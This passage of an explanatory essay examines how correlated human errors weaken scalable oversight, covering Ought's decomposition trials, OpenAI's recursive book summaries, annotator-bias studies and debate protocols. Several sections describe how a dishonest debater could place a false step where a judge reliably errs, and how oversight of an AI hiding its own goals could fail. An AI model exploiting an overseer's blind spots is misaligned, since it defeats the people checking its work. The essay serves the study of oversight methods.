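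One version needed about 32 judgments per tree and the other about seven, so giving each judgment to a different person would have taken about 39 people per tree. Ought's pool was larger than that in October 2019, but its members worked an average of two and a half hours a week. The researchers also had to balance avoiding contamination against other needs, including giving participants a reliable stream of work.

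Ought's precautions were aimed at carry-over and relied partly on judges noticing it in themselves. A judge may well report remembering a detail from an earlier step, but may not report having formed a favourable impression of the argument. Excluding contaminated judgments also does not remove stable errors, such as a habit of overlooking missing evidence.

Ought released the trees, evaluations and written explanations as a data file, but did not say whether each evaluation comes with an identifier for the judge. Different people judged each step, so the 1,552 judgments at depth 2 contain more than 5,000 pairs of estimates of the same step. Even without identifiers, comparing these pairs with the experts' estimates would show how strongly two judges' errors correlate. This correlation would include errors caused by misleading quotes as well as by habits of thought.

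With identifiers, one could also measure how much a single judge's errors have in common. Take each estimate's deviation from the average for its step, and split it into three parts: the judge's general lean, a part that is the same for all of that judge's estimates in one tree, and a remainder. If these have variances J, T and E, the correlations between two deviations by the same judge are

steps in different trees: J/(J + T + E)

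steps in the same tree: (J + T)/(J + T + E).

The difference between the two indicates how much it matters that both steps belong to the same argument. T would include both carry-over and stable opinions about a particular film or subject. The times of the judgments could help separate these, since carry-over should affect a judge's later steps in a tree but not the first. The estimate would probably be too low, because the researchers had already removed judgments that participants reported as contaminated.

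Identifiers would also allow a direct test of the effect of reusing people. Researchers could assemble simulated panels from the existing judgments, some with the same person judging several steps of a tree and others with a different person judging each step, and count how many false claims each kind of panel accepts. With only 25 false claims, the test could reveal only a large difference.

### What Ought did next

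Ought (2020) wrote that it had ended its human experiments at the end of 2019 and had since built Elicit, at first a tool for forecasters. In Ought's *AMA*, a question-and-answer session in August 2022, its staff recalled that choosing a suitable task had been about as hard as choosing a method. When an experiment failed, they often could not tell whether the method was at fault or the task was too complicated to test it. Their findings had "seemed brittle" and depended heavily on assumptions about the task. They hoped building a product would show them more clearly which tasks mattered.

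By then Elicit had become a research assistant that used language models to answer questions about scientific papers. A system might determine whether a study was double-blind, for instance, by checking separately whether the participants and the researchers knew who had received a placebo. In September 2023, Ought (2023) announced that it had spun Elicit off as a public benefit corporation and moved most of its staff there.

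Ought's later research still decomposed questions but replaced most of the people with a language model. In *Iterated Decomposition* (2023), a human developer decides how to split a question about a scientific paper, and the model carries out the steps and occasionally makes a choice of its own. Separate calls to a model, like Hugh's memoryless copies, can avoid carry-over but not stable errors. The developer looks for such failures by comparing the results with known correct answers, tracing each mistake to the step that caused it, and revising that step. Mosaic's participants could have done the same, because SAT questions have an answer key, unlike the questions amplification is meant for.

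## OpenAI's book summaries, with one labeler pool for the whole tree

Ought's participants answered the questions in their trees themselves. A team at OpenAI, including Christiano, instead trained a model to do the whole tree and asked people only for training examples and judgments. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that summarises short passages of a novel, then summarises the summaries, until one summary covers the entire book. The team regards this as a form of iterated amplification in which a program splits the task and training starts from the leaves. OpenAI's *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021) calls the project the "first large-scale empirical work on scaling alignment techniques".

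### One model for every level

The training books were mostly fiction and averaged more than 100,000 words. The program cuts a book into about 200 passages of roughly 600 tokens each (a token is a word or part of one), and the model summarises each passage. The program then joins 10 to 13 neighbouring summaries into a new text, which the model also summarises. A tree usually has four levels of summaries.

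A passage from the middle of a novel makes little sense alone, so each task also includes summaries of earlier parts of the book. An error in one summary can therefore spread to the summaries of later passages as well as up the tree. For example, if one summary names the wrong brother as a murderer, later ones may repeat the mistake.

Labelers wrote summaries, called demonstrations, and made comparisons by choosing the better of two summaries from the model. GPT-3 first learned to imitate the demonstrations. A separate reward model learned to predict which summary labelers would prefer, and reinforcement learning then adjusted the summarising model, called the policy, to get high predicted rewards. Wu and colleagues at first trained separate policies for the two lowest levels, but a single policy worked better, and they used one for all levels from then on.

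Splitting the books saved labelers a lot of time. A labeler needed over 12 hours to read a whole book and another hour to summarise it, more than 50 times as long as a single small task. Labelers produced about 100,000 demonstrations and comparisons, and in the same time they could have summarised at most 2,000 whole books.

### Forty-two labelers

Wu and colleagues thank 42 labelers by name. If these were all the labelers and they shared the work equally, each supplied about 2,400 labels. All were fluent in English, and most were native speakers. A second labeler often gave detailed feedback on a task, and the first could reply. Labelers and researchers also talked frequently on Slack.

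Many of the labelers had already worked on an earlier OpenAI project, and Wu and colleagues largely copied its selection process, which *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes. New labelers practised on a shared set of summaries, and for some they immediately learned which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept people who worked fast enough and agreed with them often enough. Labelers could also discuss difficult comparisons in a shared chat room.

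All this probably reduced individual mistakes, but it also made the labelers more alike, which raises the correlation γ between different people's errors. OpenAI selected labelers in a similar way for InstructGPT, a later model trained on human feedback. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), agreeing with the researchers less than 75 per cent of the time counted against an applicant.

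In the earlier project, labelers agreed with one another on 72 per cent of comparisons and with the researchers on about 73 per cent. These figures show no sign of a bias that labelers had and researchers lacked. But they would not reveal a bias shared by both groups, and the training would have passed any bias of the researchers on to the labelers.

Taking the majority of three labelers raised agreement with the researchers from 72 to 77 per cent. If the labelers had disagreed with the researchers independently of one another, agreement would have risen to about 81 per cent. In the beta-binomial model, the smaller gain corresponds to a correlation of about 0.18 between two labelers' errors. Part of this correlation comes from the researchers, because when a researcher makes an odd choice, all three labelers are counted as wrong. Stiennon and colleagues still usually collected only one label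 per comparison, to cover more comparisons.

For the final test of the book summaries, two labelers read each of 40 popular books published in 2020 and rated the model's summaries. They agreed on which of two summaries was better nearly 80 per cent of the time. High agreement is reassuring only if errors are independent. Two people who each err with probability p, and whose errors have correlation ρ, agree with probability

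1 − 2p(1 − p)(1 − ρ).

If two people agree 80 per cent of the time, each is wrong 11 per cent of the time when ρ = 0 and 28 per cent when ρ = 0.5.

### How training merges the labelers into one judge

Suppose one labeler, Hugh, prefers summaries that report dramatic events to summaries that mention small signs of what a character feels. This preference affects his comparisons. The reward model learns from them without information about who made them, and the policy learns from the reward model. The policy writes all the summaries in the tree, so any part of Hugh's preference that it has learned affects all of them.

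As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out, the standard way of modelling preferences assumes that all annotators judge in the same way. When they don't, the reward model learns a mixture. If labeler w supplies a share π_w of the labels and prefers summary y to summary y′ with probability P_w, the reward model aims at

P(y preferred to y′) = Σ π_w P_w,

where the sum runs over all labelers.

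This averaging helps if the labelers' leans are independent. With 42 labelers contributing equally, the average lean is then typically 1/√42, or 15 per cent, as large as one person's. Hugh's taste for drama would have little effect if the other 41 didn't share it. But suppose 30 of the 42 labelers share it. The reward model then predicts that the dramatic summary will usually win, so the policy learns to write it for almost every passage of every book, although 12 labelers would have chosen the other one.

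Even a slight majority can matter, because reinforcement learning magnifies small differences in reward. A penalty for moving away from the original model limits this. If β is the strength of the penalty and r the predicted reward, the policy that best balances the two multiplies the original odds of writing y instead of y′ by

exp[(r(y) − r(y′))/β].

The difference in reward is the logarithm of the odds that labelers prefer y. If they prefer it 52.4 per cent of the time, the difference is 0.096. With β = 0.02, the value Wu and colleagues used in most runs, the odds of writing y rise by a factor of about 120. Training stops before reaching this ideal policy, so the actual effect would be smaller.

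The figure of 52.4 per cent comes from an experiment on word choice in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025). The paper compared two versions of Meta's Llama model, one from before training on human feedback and one from after. The later version used some words far more often. For example, "nuanced" rose from 0.6 to 51.4 occurrences per million words. Juzek and Ward then showed people pairs of scientific abstracts that differed in how many of these overused words they contained. In 4,039 ratings, people chose the abstract with more of them 52.4 per cent of the time.

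This fits the idea that training magnifies a slight preference, but the evidence is mixed. In pairs where the wordier abstract contained "nuanced", people chose that abstract only 46.6 per cent of the time. The two Llama versions also differed in other parts of their training, and Juzek and Ward do not claim to have established the cause. Magnification can also begin before reinforcement learning. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) finds that reward models may rely more heavily than people do on superficial features that happen to correlate with preferred answers in the training data.

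Later steps can correct fewer of a merged judge's errors than of a pool's. In a pool, Ines and Omar could outvote Hugh or catch his mistakes. But three summaries by the same policy are like three votes by Hugh, and a policy that combines its own summaries is like Hugh checking his own work. Merging does less harm when the parent averages estimates, because the average of many people's answers already contains their average lean, and a policy trained on equal shares from the same people has roughly the same lean.

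Wu and colleagues report that their policy at some point strongly favoured summaries that began by saying that a character "reflects". They attribute this quirk to reinforcement learning reducing variety, not to the labelers. To limit the problem, they started each new round of reinforcement learning from a model trained only to imitate demonstrations. This discards quirks that the previous policy picked up, but it doesn't remove a labeler's habit, because they generally trained each new reward model on all the comparisons collected so far.

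### Who labelled which part of a book

A labeler worked on one node at a time. In some tasks above the leaves, people had written the summaries below the node, so one labeler's mistake could pass directly into another's task, as it could in Ought's trees. But a model usually wrote these summaries, and then a labeler's mistake could reach another's task only through the model's training. In the last phase, the researchers chose nodes at random, first picking a level of the tree and then a task at that level. This would tend to spread a labeler's work over different books, although Wu and colleagues do not say how they assigned these tasks to people.

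For much of the project, however, labelers worked only on the opening of each book. They typically did all of its passages in a row, usually 10 to 13, because they could work faster with the earlier text already in mind. Wu and colleagues called this "contamination", the same word Ought used, and later counted it among their mistakes because labelers knew more than the model did.

Carry-over of this kind can turn into a stable error in the model. Suppose a labeler remembers from the second passage that Anna is Karl's sister, a fact missing from the summaries the model receives. In the fifth passage, the labeler writes "his sister Anna" in a demonstration. This is correct, but the model is trained on a summary that includes a family relationship missing from its input, and it may learn to invent such relationships. Labelers reported that the finished system often got relationships between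 characters wrong, but nobody traced this to carry-over.

Labelers also usually compared three summaries of the same text with one another, giving three comparisons for one reading. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the data more correlated, since someone who misreads the passage may get all three wrong. They estimate that reading a passage takes about 2.5 minutes and each comparison 1.5 minutes, so three comparisons take 7 minutes for one person and 12 minutes in total for three people who each read the passage and make one. If r is the correlation between errors in the same set of three, the set is worth 3/(1 + 2r) independent judgments. It therefore gives more information per minute than three separate readers as long as r is below about 0.36.

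### Errors on the way up

The largest model's summaries of whole books earned 6 out of 7 more than 5 per cent of the time and 5 out of 7 more than 15 per cent. On average they were much worse than summaries by people. They also received clearly lower ratings than the same kind of model received on any single task within a tree. Wu and colleagues explain that errors from every level add up in the final summary.

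During training, labelers judged a summary only against the text the model had received, which at the upper levels consisted of other summaries. A labeler would therefore approve a faithful summary of a false one, and the reward model would learn to reward it. Wu and colleagues would have liked labelers to consult the original book when the summaries were confusing or contradictory, which might have stopped some errors from accumulating. They decided against it because their models could read only short texts and it would have complicated the work.

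Some errors began at the leaves for reasons unrelated to labelers' habits. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants to dance, but the model saw only the passage and reported a marriage proposal. Many careful readers would probably make the same mistake from the passage alone. Ought's judges made similar mistakes when the quotes they saw were misleading.

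Independent errors would also accumulate, so the low ratings for whole books are not evidence of correlated errors. Correlation can even reduce the accumulation, as it did in the ten-step branch about the tunnel.

A third possible cause is distribution shift, which occurs when a model receives inputs unlike those it learned from. Each policy learned to combine summaries written by an earlier model, but in use it had to combine its own. Labelers also agreed with one another less when the summaries they worked from were less coherent. Wu and colleagues found that training on the whole tree was no better than training on the opening section of each book, and they were unsure why.

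The study did not separate labelers' shared habits from lost context or distribution shift as causes of errors. Researchers could test for shared habits by dividing the 42 labelers into two groups, training a separate policy on each group's labels, and having both policies summarise the same books. If only one policy made a certain type of error, and the error recurred when the training was repeated, that would suggest it came from that group's labelers. Errors that both policies made could come from the method or from habits common to all 42 labelers. To tell these apart, the researchers would need people from outside the pool to judge the summaries, because the labelers who rated the finished summaries might share the same habits and so approve of the results.

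### Models that learn who wrote the data

*Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) provides more direct evidence that models pick up the habits of individual annotators. It covers three datasets in which crowdworkers had written questions or sentences for testing language models. Geva, Goldberg and Berant trained BERT, a language model from 2018, with and without a code identifying who had written each example.

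| Dataset | Annotators | Accuracy without identifier | Accuracy with identifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 84 | 52.2 per cent | 56.4 per cent |
| CommonsenseQA | 132 | 53.6 per cent | 55.3 per cent |
| MNLI | 380 | 82.9 per cent | 84.5 per cent |

The gain for CommonsenseQA was not statistically significant, but the model could often recognise authors from their writing alone. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored between 0.76 and 0.91 for the five most productive authors in CommonsenseQA, and 0.8 for a person who had written 24 per cent of OpenBookQA. In MNLI, where about 400,000 examples were divided more evenly among authors, all five scores were below 0.5.

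Geva and colleagues then tested the model on examples from annotators whose work was not in its training data. For OpenBookQA, they held out five groups of five annotators, one group at a time. Accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower than on random test sets of the same size. Results for the other two datasets were mixed, with drops of up to about 10 points for CommonsenseQA and 5 for MNLI.

To test whether new annotators just wrote harder questions, the researchers moved 10 to 30 per cent of one annotator's examples into the training set and removed other examples to keep its size constant. In OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, accuracy on that annotator's remaining examples rose by 10 to 20 points, which suggests that the model had not previously learned the annotator's habits. Accuracy barely changed in MNLI.

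These annotators wrote text, so their work resembles the demonstrations in the book project more than the comparisons. Wu and colleagues note that a comparison provides less than one bit of information, while a demonstration may provide thousands. A labeler's style can therefore affect a demonstration in many ways, but can affect a comparison only by changing which summary the labeler prefers.

A person's habits are easier to detect from many answers than from one. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026) studied four annotators who judged pairs of sentences and explained their judgments. A classifier identified the right annotator from a single answer 57.3 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. From the average of 50 answers by the same person, it was right 96.4 per cent of the time. Averaging largely cancels the content of the sentences,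 which differs from answer to answer, and leaves the person's habits. A set of 2,400 labels from one person is therefore ample data for a model to learn such habits.

In *Beyond Demographics* (2025), language models trained to predict individual people's ratings did not generalise well to people outside the training data, and adding those people's demographic details made almost no difference. A project therefore can't rely on a new labeler's age or gender to predict that person's errors.

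### Annotators in newer preference data

Work on preference data also suggests that the choice of annotators can change what a model learns. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed annotators from two datasets if their answers were inconsistent. The majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful then changed for 18.6 per cent of prompts, and average ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Having fewer annotators can change some verdicts anyway, but the researchers found that the inconsistency pushed ratings in a particular direction, so it would not average out.

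Removing inconsistent annotators doesn't remove errors that the remaining annotators make consistently. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of one annotator who takes "helpful" to mean informative and another who takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Both may answer perfectly consistently, and a reward model will still blend the two meanings into one score.

Working conditions might also bias different people in the same direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that stressful work could shift the preferences of everyone who does it. Their model averages over annotators' states much as the formula above averages over labelers. Agreement checks would not catch such a shift, since the annotators would still agree with one another. They present a plan for testing this hypothesis but report no measurements.

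Testing any of these ideas requires data on individual annotators. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) notes that HelpSteer2, a widely available preference dataset, originally contained only the average of five annotators' scores but now includes the individual scores. Five scores of 2 have the same average as scores of 1, 1, 2, 3 and 3, so a reward model trained only on averages cannot learn the difference.

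## Debate protocols for a human judge who is always wrong on some questions

The book-summary project trained a model on its labelers' judgments, so the model could learn any habit that most of them shared. Some researchers who work on debate, a close relative of amplification, instead assume that the human judge will keep making certain mistakes, and look for a procedure whose final answer does not depend on those mistakes.

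### One path through the tree

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018), having come upon the idea while trying to understand amplification better. Two AI systems, usually called Alice and Bob, argue before a human judge, and training rewards the winner. In one example, they debate where the judge should go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. Beaches, weather and many other considerations also matter, but the judge hears only this line of argument. If Bob always attacks the weakest point of Alice's case, her winning on one line of argument is evidence about the whole tree of possible arguments.

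Debate can save a lot of human effort. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) analyses debates in which Alice writes out every step of a calculation and Bob points to one he thinks is wrong. If the calculation has a million steps, the judge needs to read only about 23 bits, 20 to find the step and 3 to check it.

Debate also makes a single error by the judge much more serious. A wrong leaf answer in amplification is one of many that feed into the result, but in a debate it may be the only one that counts, and the debaters influence which one it is. Suppose Hugh judges a debate about the transit tree, and Alice knows that he trusts planners' forecasts. She can put the false step of her argument in a forecast. Bob then correctly identifies the false step, but Hugh still sides with Alice. The tree has 131 different leaf questions. If Hugh is wrong on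 1 per cent of questions and his errors are scattered independently, there is a 73 per cent chance that the tree contains at least one question he gets wrong, where a debater could place a false step.

### How the theory models the judge

Irving and colleagues replace the human with a function that labels each statement true or false, and acknowledge that the judges in their theory are "limited but free of error". They worry that real judges may show belief bias, the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion fits what one already believes. Their suggested remedies include a majority vote of several randomly chosen judges, better instructions, and practice.

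In the 2023 model of doubly-efficient debate, the judge's answers vary at random. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a researcher who asks an AI system to review studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. One debater, Alice, leaves out a study and predicts that three quarters of people would say it has a clear methodological flaw. If the other debater, Bob, disputes this, the question goes to human raters. Alice wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to three quarters.

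Asking more raters removes chance variation from that share, but it doesn't show whether the three quarters are right. It also requires the raters to be different people. If a project asks only Hugh, Ines and Omar, and each always gives the same answer, the share can only be 0, a third, two thirds or 1, however often the project asks them. The proof requires about 20 million samples of a single answer, even for a computation whose result is no more sensitive than the answers it uses. Practical versions would surely need far fewer, but a small pool would still have to answer the same question repeatedly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debate can work when the judge gives wrong answers on some questions.

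*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) addresses a different weakness, which is that a dishonest Alice can split a claim into many subclaims, one of them false, so that neither debater can tell which. In the paper's protocol, Bob gives each subclaim a probability, and Alice has to pick one of these probabilities and say whether it is too high or too low. If neither can locate the flaw, Bob can lower all the probabilities slightly, and Alice cannot show that any particular one is wrong.

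For an honest Alice to win, small errors in the subclaims must not have a large effect on the conclusion. Suppose each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε. The argument is stable with constant λ if the conclusion is then wrong with probability at most

λε,

whatever the correlation between the errors. In the researchers' example, two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the question is whether a majority do. Here λ = 4. Suppose there are 60 studies, 40 of them favourable, and each favourable one has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the majority disappears about 0.5 per cent of the time. If the 40 form four groups of ten, and exactly one group fails on 40 per cent of occasions, it disappears 40 per cent of the time. For the ten-step branch about the tunnel's opening date, λ = 10, and the worst pattern is the opposite one,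 in which no two errors ever coincide.

However, these errors are in Bob's estimates. The human judge still gives one fixed answer to each question, and that answer counts as the truth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic human error as a problem for future work.

Theorists have since begun to relax this model. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) allows the human to carry out a check incorrectly, and its guarantees depend on a limit on how often this happens in each round. Such limits can be added up without assuming that errors are independent, so if each of ten rounds goes wrong at most 1 per cent of the time, the chance of any error is at most 10 per cent. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) gives a protocol in which Bob may win by showing that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors. No protocol that treats human judgment as a black box can perform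 better, so extending debate to further problems would require a model of how the human makes judgments.

### Letting Bob overwrite some of the answers

Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, starts from a computation that would give safe answers if the human made no errors, or only random ones. He then replaces the assumption of a reliable human with a weaker one. If μ is a probability distribution over questions, the human is wrong on at most a fraction ε of them:

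Pr(human is wrong on x) ≤ ε, for x drawn from μ.

Nobody knows which questions these are. The assumption doesn't require errors to be independent, so all of Hugh's mistakes may concern forecasts.

The protocol gives Bob, who is trying to refute Alice's claim, a matching power. He chooses a set of questions that makes up at most a fraction ε of μ. Whenever the human answers one of them during the debate, Bob may replace the answer with anything he likes. If Alice's false claim depends on Hugh's trust in forecasts, Bob can put the questions about those forecasts in his set and correct the answers. Irving concludes that if both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that tolerates an ε-fraction of errors. He is less sure what happens when their computing power is limited.

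Bob can also use this power against true claims. Suppose μ gives equal weight to the transit tree's 131 leaf questions and ε is 1 per cent, so that Bob can overwrite one answer. He can then defeat the ten-step branch, because every step must hold. He can also defeat the average of 60 cost estimates by writing in an absurdly large number, although a median would barely move. Alice could protect the ten-step branch by giving two pieces of evidence for each step, either of which is sufficient. But if both pieces rest on the same forecast, Bob can remove them together. She needs support from different questions, which also protects an argument against a stable error.

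### Which questions does ε refer to?

Irving points out that the protocol is incomplete until someone specifies μ. One option is a natural distribution, such as the questions people are normally asked. Another is the distribution of questions that trained debaters put to the judge. The two may be very different. Perhaps only 1 per cent of the questions Hugh is ordinarily asked concern forecasts, but most of the questions in a debate about transit might. He could then be right 99 per cent of the time in general and wrong most of the time in the debate.

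If Hugh's error rate in ordinary life is ε, and no question is more than c times as common in debates, then his error rate in debates is at most cε. When ε is 1 per cent, this limit is 5 per cent for c = 5, but for c = 100 it is 100 per cent, which guarantees nothing. Debaters who learn to win have a reason to raise c, because the judge may be weakest on unusual questions.

The second option avoids this problem, and developers can find the distribution of questions by watching the trained debaters. But they still have to assume that the human is right on nearly all of those questions, and further training may change the questions.

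### A copy of Bob that forgets

Bob's set may contain far too many questions to list. Irving suggests representing it by a saved copy of Bob, named Cliff, made after the debaters have received the main question but before they start arguing. Cliff then answers whether a given question belongs to the set. The system resets him to the saved state before each query, so he doesn't remember earlier ones. Before the debate, it also draws sample questions from μ and checks that Cliff doesn't reject too many of them.

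Without the reset, Cliff could accept almost everything during the check and then reject whichever answers turned out to matter. With it, his decision depends only on the question, so Bob can't let a forecast stand in one branch and overwrite it in another. HCH likewise requires Hugh's copies to forget earlier questions. Software can reset Cliff, but the protocol doesn't reset the human judge, whose answers may still depend on what came before. RogerDearnaley, a commenter on the post, objected that people also make more mistakes when tired, rushed or manipulated, and that their abilities differ. If a judge can be right about a forecast in the morning and wrong about it in the afternoon, it is hard to describe the judge's errors as a fraction ε of questions the judge always gets wrong.

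Cliff also has to decide in advance which of all possible questions to reject, which could be very hard. It would be easier to decide gradually as the debate moves down the tree, giving each branch a share of the allowance. Irving does not know how to do this, because different branches can ask overlapping questions. The construction and maintenance branches of the transit tree might both ask whether the same old tunnel kept to its forecast. If each branch has its own allowance, Bob may use up allowance on that question twice, or reject it in one branch but not the other. A single stable error also does the most damage on shared questions like this, so a protocol would have to handle them well.

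### What if Bob overwrites everything that matters?

Wei Dai, another commenter, argued that even a tiny ε may allow too many errors. He replaced the human with an oracle that can determine whether any computer program eventually stops. If the debate is about one program and μ spreads its weight evenly over all programs, the questions relevant to that program are a minute fraction of the total. Bob can therefore overwrite all of them, and Alice would lose unless she could prove the answer without the oracle. Dai asked whether Bob chooses his set after seeing the main question, which he does in the version with Cliff.

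The transit tree has the same problem. If μ covers a million questions equally and ε is 0.1 per cent, Bob can overwrite 1,000 answers, nearly eight times as many as the tree contains. A narrower μ would let him overwrite fewer answers, but then someone has to justify the claim that the judge is reliable on that narrower set.

Dai also asked how anyone could determine ε when there are no correct answers to compare with. Irving replied to this question but not to the argument about the oracle. One of the two methods he suggested is to put more resources into some questions, for instance by giving a team of experts more time, and compare the resulting answers with the judge's. This requires knowing μ, which he considers hard, and it also requires many questions. If the team and the judge agree on all of n randomly drawn questions, one can be 95 per cent confident that their overall rate of disagreement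 is below about 3/n, so confirming a rate below 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 questions. The comparison would still miss mistakes that the team shares with the judge.

The other method is to raise ε until the system stops making progress on useful work, and then lower it a little. Irving admitted that this option "isn't amazing". It finds the largest error rate that the system can guard against while still making progress, which may be smaller than the judge's actual error rate.

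### Asking a different question

Irving notes that if a person is systematically wrong on some questions, a reliable computation has to use different ones. For example, if Hugh is asked "Is the tunnel's forecast realistic?", he may rely on his general trust in planners. The project could instead ask him two separate questions, what an earlier tunnel was expected to cost and what it did cost. Neither answer depends on his trust in planners, so he can look up both figures correctly while still holding that belief, and a calculator can compare them.

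Irving and colleagues cite research in which people scored higher on science tests when the instructions directed them towards knowledge rather than belief, which is some evidence that wording matters. If some of Hugh's errors depend on the wording, a majority vote over differently worded versions of a question can remove most of them, as repeated votes did with his slips in the worked example.

Rewording fails when every version leads Hugh back to the same belief. If no completed tunnel resembles the planned one, somebody has to judge whether the old overruns are relevant, and Hugh may decide that modern planners know better. Like Christiano's vote, a vote over several versions can do harm if most of them mislead Hugh. Debaters who choose the wording can search for a version that misleads him, which is close to the problem that security amplification addresses. If Hugh recognises the question,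 he may also repeat his first answer to be consistent. Giving the new version to someone else avoids this, but doesn't help if both people hold the same mistaken belief.

### Combining answers that share an assumption

A judge who answers every subquestion reasonably may still be misled about the overall question. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, considers AI agents that research whether the next AI system is safe. Suppose they produce ten papers, each giving some evidence that the system is not secretly pursuing its own goals. If all ten rely on the same theory of how such systems behave, an error in that theory could make them all wrong.

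Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the risk starts at 50 per cent and each paper halves the odds. Ten independent papers would reduce the risk to about 0.1 per cent. But suppose a reader of all ten still gives a 10 per cent chance that their shared theory is false and the papers are worthless. If the theory is false, the risk is still 50 per cent, so the overall risk is about 5 per cent, some 50 times higher.

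Bowkis and colleagues list three sources of such correlation:

- AI agents share training data, training methods and internal parameters.
- Human reviewers share systematic biases.
- The research itself shares assumptions, methods and concepts.

Errors in a group of papers can depend on one another even if no two of them are correlated. For example, with three papers, it might be equally likely that none is wrong, that only the first and second are, that only the first and third are, or that only the second and third are. If one paper turns out to be wrong, each of the others still has a one-half chance of being wrong, but exactly one of them must be. A project that measured only correlations between pairs would miss this.

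According to Bowkis and colleagues, existing oversight methods, including amplification and debate, assume that one person can give a clear and correct judgment on each subtask. They say these methods also don't deal satisfactorily with subtask answers that are probabilities and depend on one another. Debate, for instance, typically breaks a claim into a deductive argument, in which the conclusion follows if every part is true. The researchers still expect decomposition to help wherever the parts are easier to judge than the whole. They propose testing new protocols on tasks that have complicated correlations and that experts can judge but other people can't.

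The July 2026 version of prover-estimator debate can represent some of this dependence. Bob gives a probability for every combination of answers to the subclaims, so he can show that two of them are likely to fail together. But q subclaims have 2^q combinations, and the bound on Bob's computation contains the factor 2^(3q), which is 512 for three subclaims and over a billion for ten. Also, when Alice picks one subclaim to pursue, the next round keeps only that subclaim's probability and drops its connection with the others.

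### A bias that many judges share

Shared reviewer bias has been hard to measure. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested people who had to check an AI system's answers in fields they didn't know. They gave 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom 48 two-answer questions each, on contract law, evidence law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. Participants first gave a probability for each answer. They then saw the answer from GPT-4, a 2023 language model, and spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. The researchers told them that the model was right most of the time but not always. It was right on 36 of the 48 questions, or 75 per cent.

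Half of the participants also received research suggestions written by the model. They were right 73 per cent of the time and the others 74 per cent, a difference that was not statistically significant. Neither group did better than someone who always accepted the model's answer. On average, participants became more confident in that answer after their research. Their confidence rose less when the model was wrong, but it still rose. One explained, "I saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer." Experts thought that only 39 per cent of the suggestions for the 12 questions the model got wrong would lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

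The spread of the scores gives a rough idea of how similar the participants' errors were. Without the suggestions, accuracy had a standard deviation of only four percentage points between people. If all of them had made independent errors 26 per cent of the time, it would have been about 6.3 points. A narrower spread is what one would expect if people tended to get the same questions wrong. Let v be the variance of accuracy between people and p̄ the average error rate. The correlation between two people's errors on the same question is then at least about

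1 − 48v/(p̄(1 − p̄)),

which is 0.6 for this group. Rounding in the published figures could put it anywhere from 0.5 to 0.7, and half marks for undecided answers may have narrowed the spread a little. With the suggestions, the standard deviation was six points, which gives a minimum of only about 0.1. Differences in ability widen the spread, so the true correlation in either group could be higher.

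Under a beta-binomial distribution with a correlation of 0.6, a majority vote of three would reduce the error rate only from 26 to 25 per cent, compared with 17 per cent if errors were independent. Some of the correlation reflects hard questions, but all the participants had also seen the same answer from the model before they started their research. A judge in a debate usually knows what Alice claims, too. If judges lean towards her claims, their errors will be concentrated on the questions where she is wrong, which matter most.

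Reading arguments for both answers may help the judge. In a preliminary experiment with 192 people, Recchia and colleagues found that participants who questioned a language model before answering were right 69 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for the model alone. Participants who first read arguments for both answers were right 73 per cent of the time. *Confirmation bias* (2025), the extended version of the paper, reports that these arguments improved accuracy when the model was wrong. Neither experiment tested a debate with several rounds, and the researchers say their results reveal little about stronger methods.

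AI judges may be harder to correct than human judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), researchers gave AI judges either correct or false beliefs before a debate and tested several ways of combining their verdicts. Across seven such tests, judges with correct beliefs became 4.0 to 7.9 points more accurate during the debate, while those with false beliefs became 1.7 to 12.6 points less accurate. This also matters for protocols with human judges, because Irving and colleagues expect a model trained to predict people's verdicts to judge most debates in their place.

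## Random assignment and diverse pools

Debate protocols are designed to work around the judge's mistakes. A project can also assign questions to people at random, so that one person's misconception isn't repeated throughout a branch, or recruit people who are likely to make different mistakes. Engineers have studied both ideas for decades in unreliable circuits and separately written programs.

### Shuffling wires between votes

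In *Probabilistic Logics*, lectures from 1952 that appeared in print in 1956, John von Neumann asked how to build a reliable computer from parts that sometimes fail. One of his basic parts has three inputs and outputs whatever the majority of them carry. Suppose the part itself fails with probability ε, and each input is wrong with probability at most η. If the three inputs ought to agree and go wrong independently, the output is wrong with probability at most

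ε + 3η².

If the inputs may depend on one another, he could guarantee only ε + 3η. This is larger than η, so errors may grow at every stage until the result is useless.

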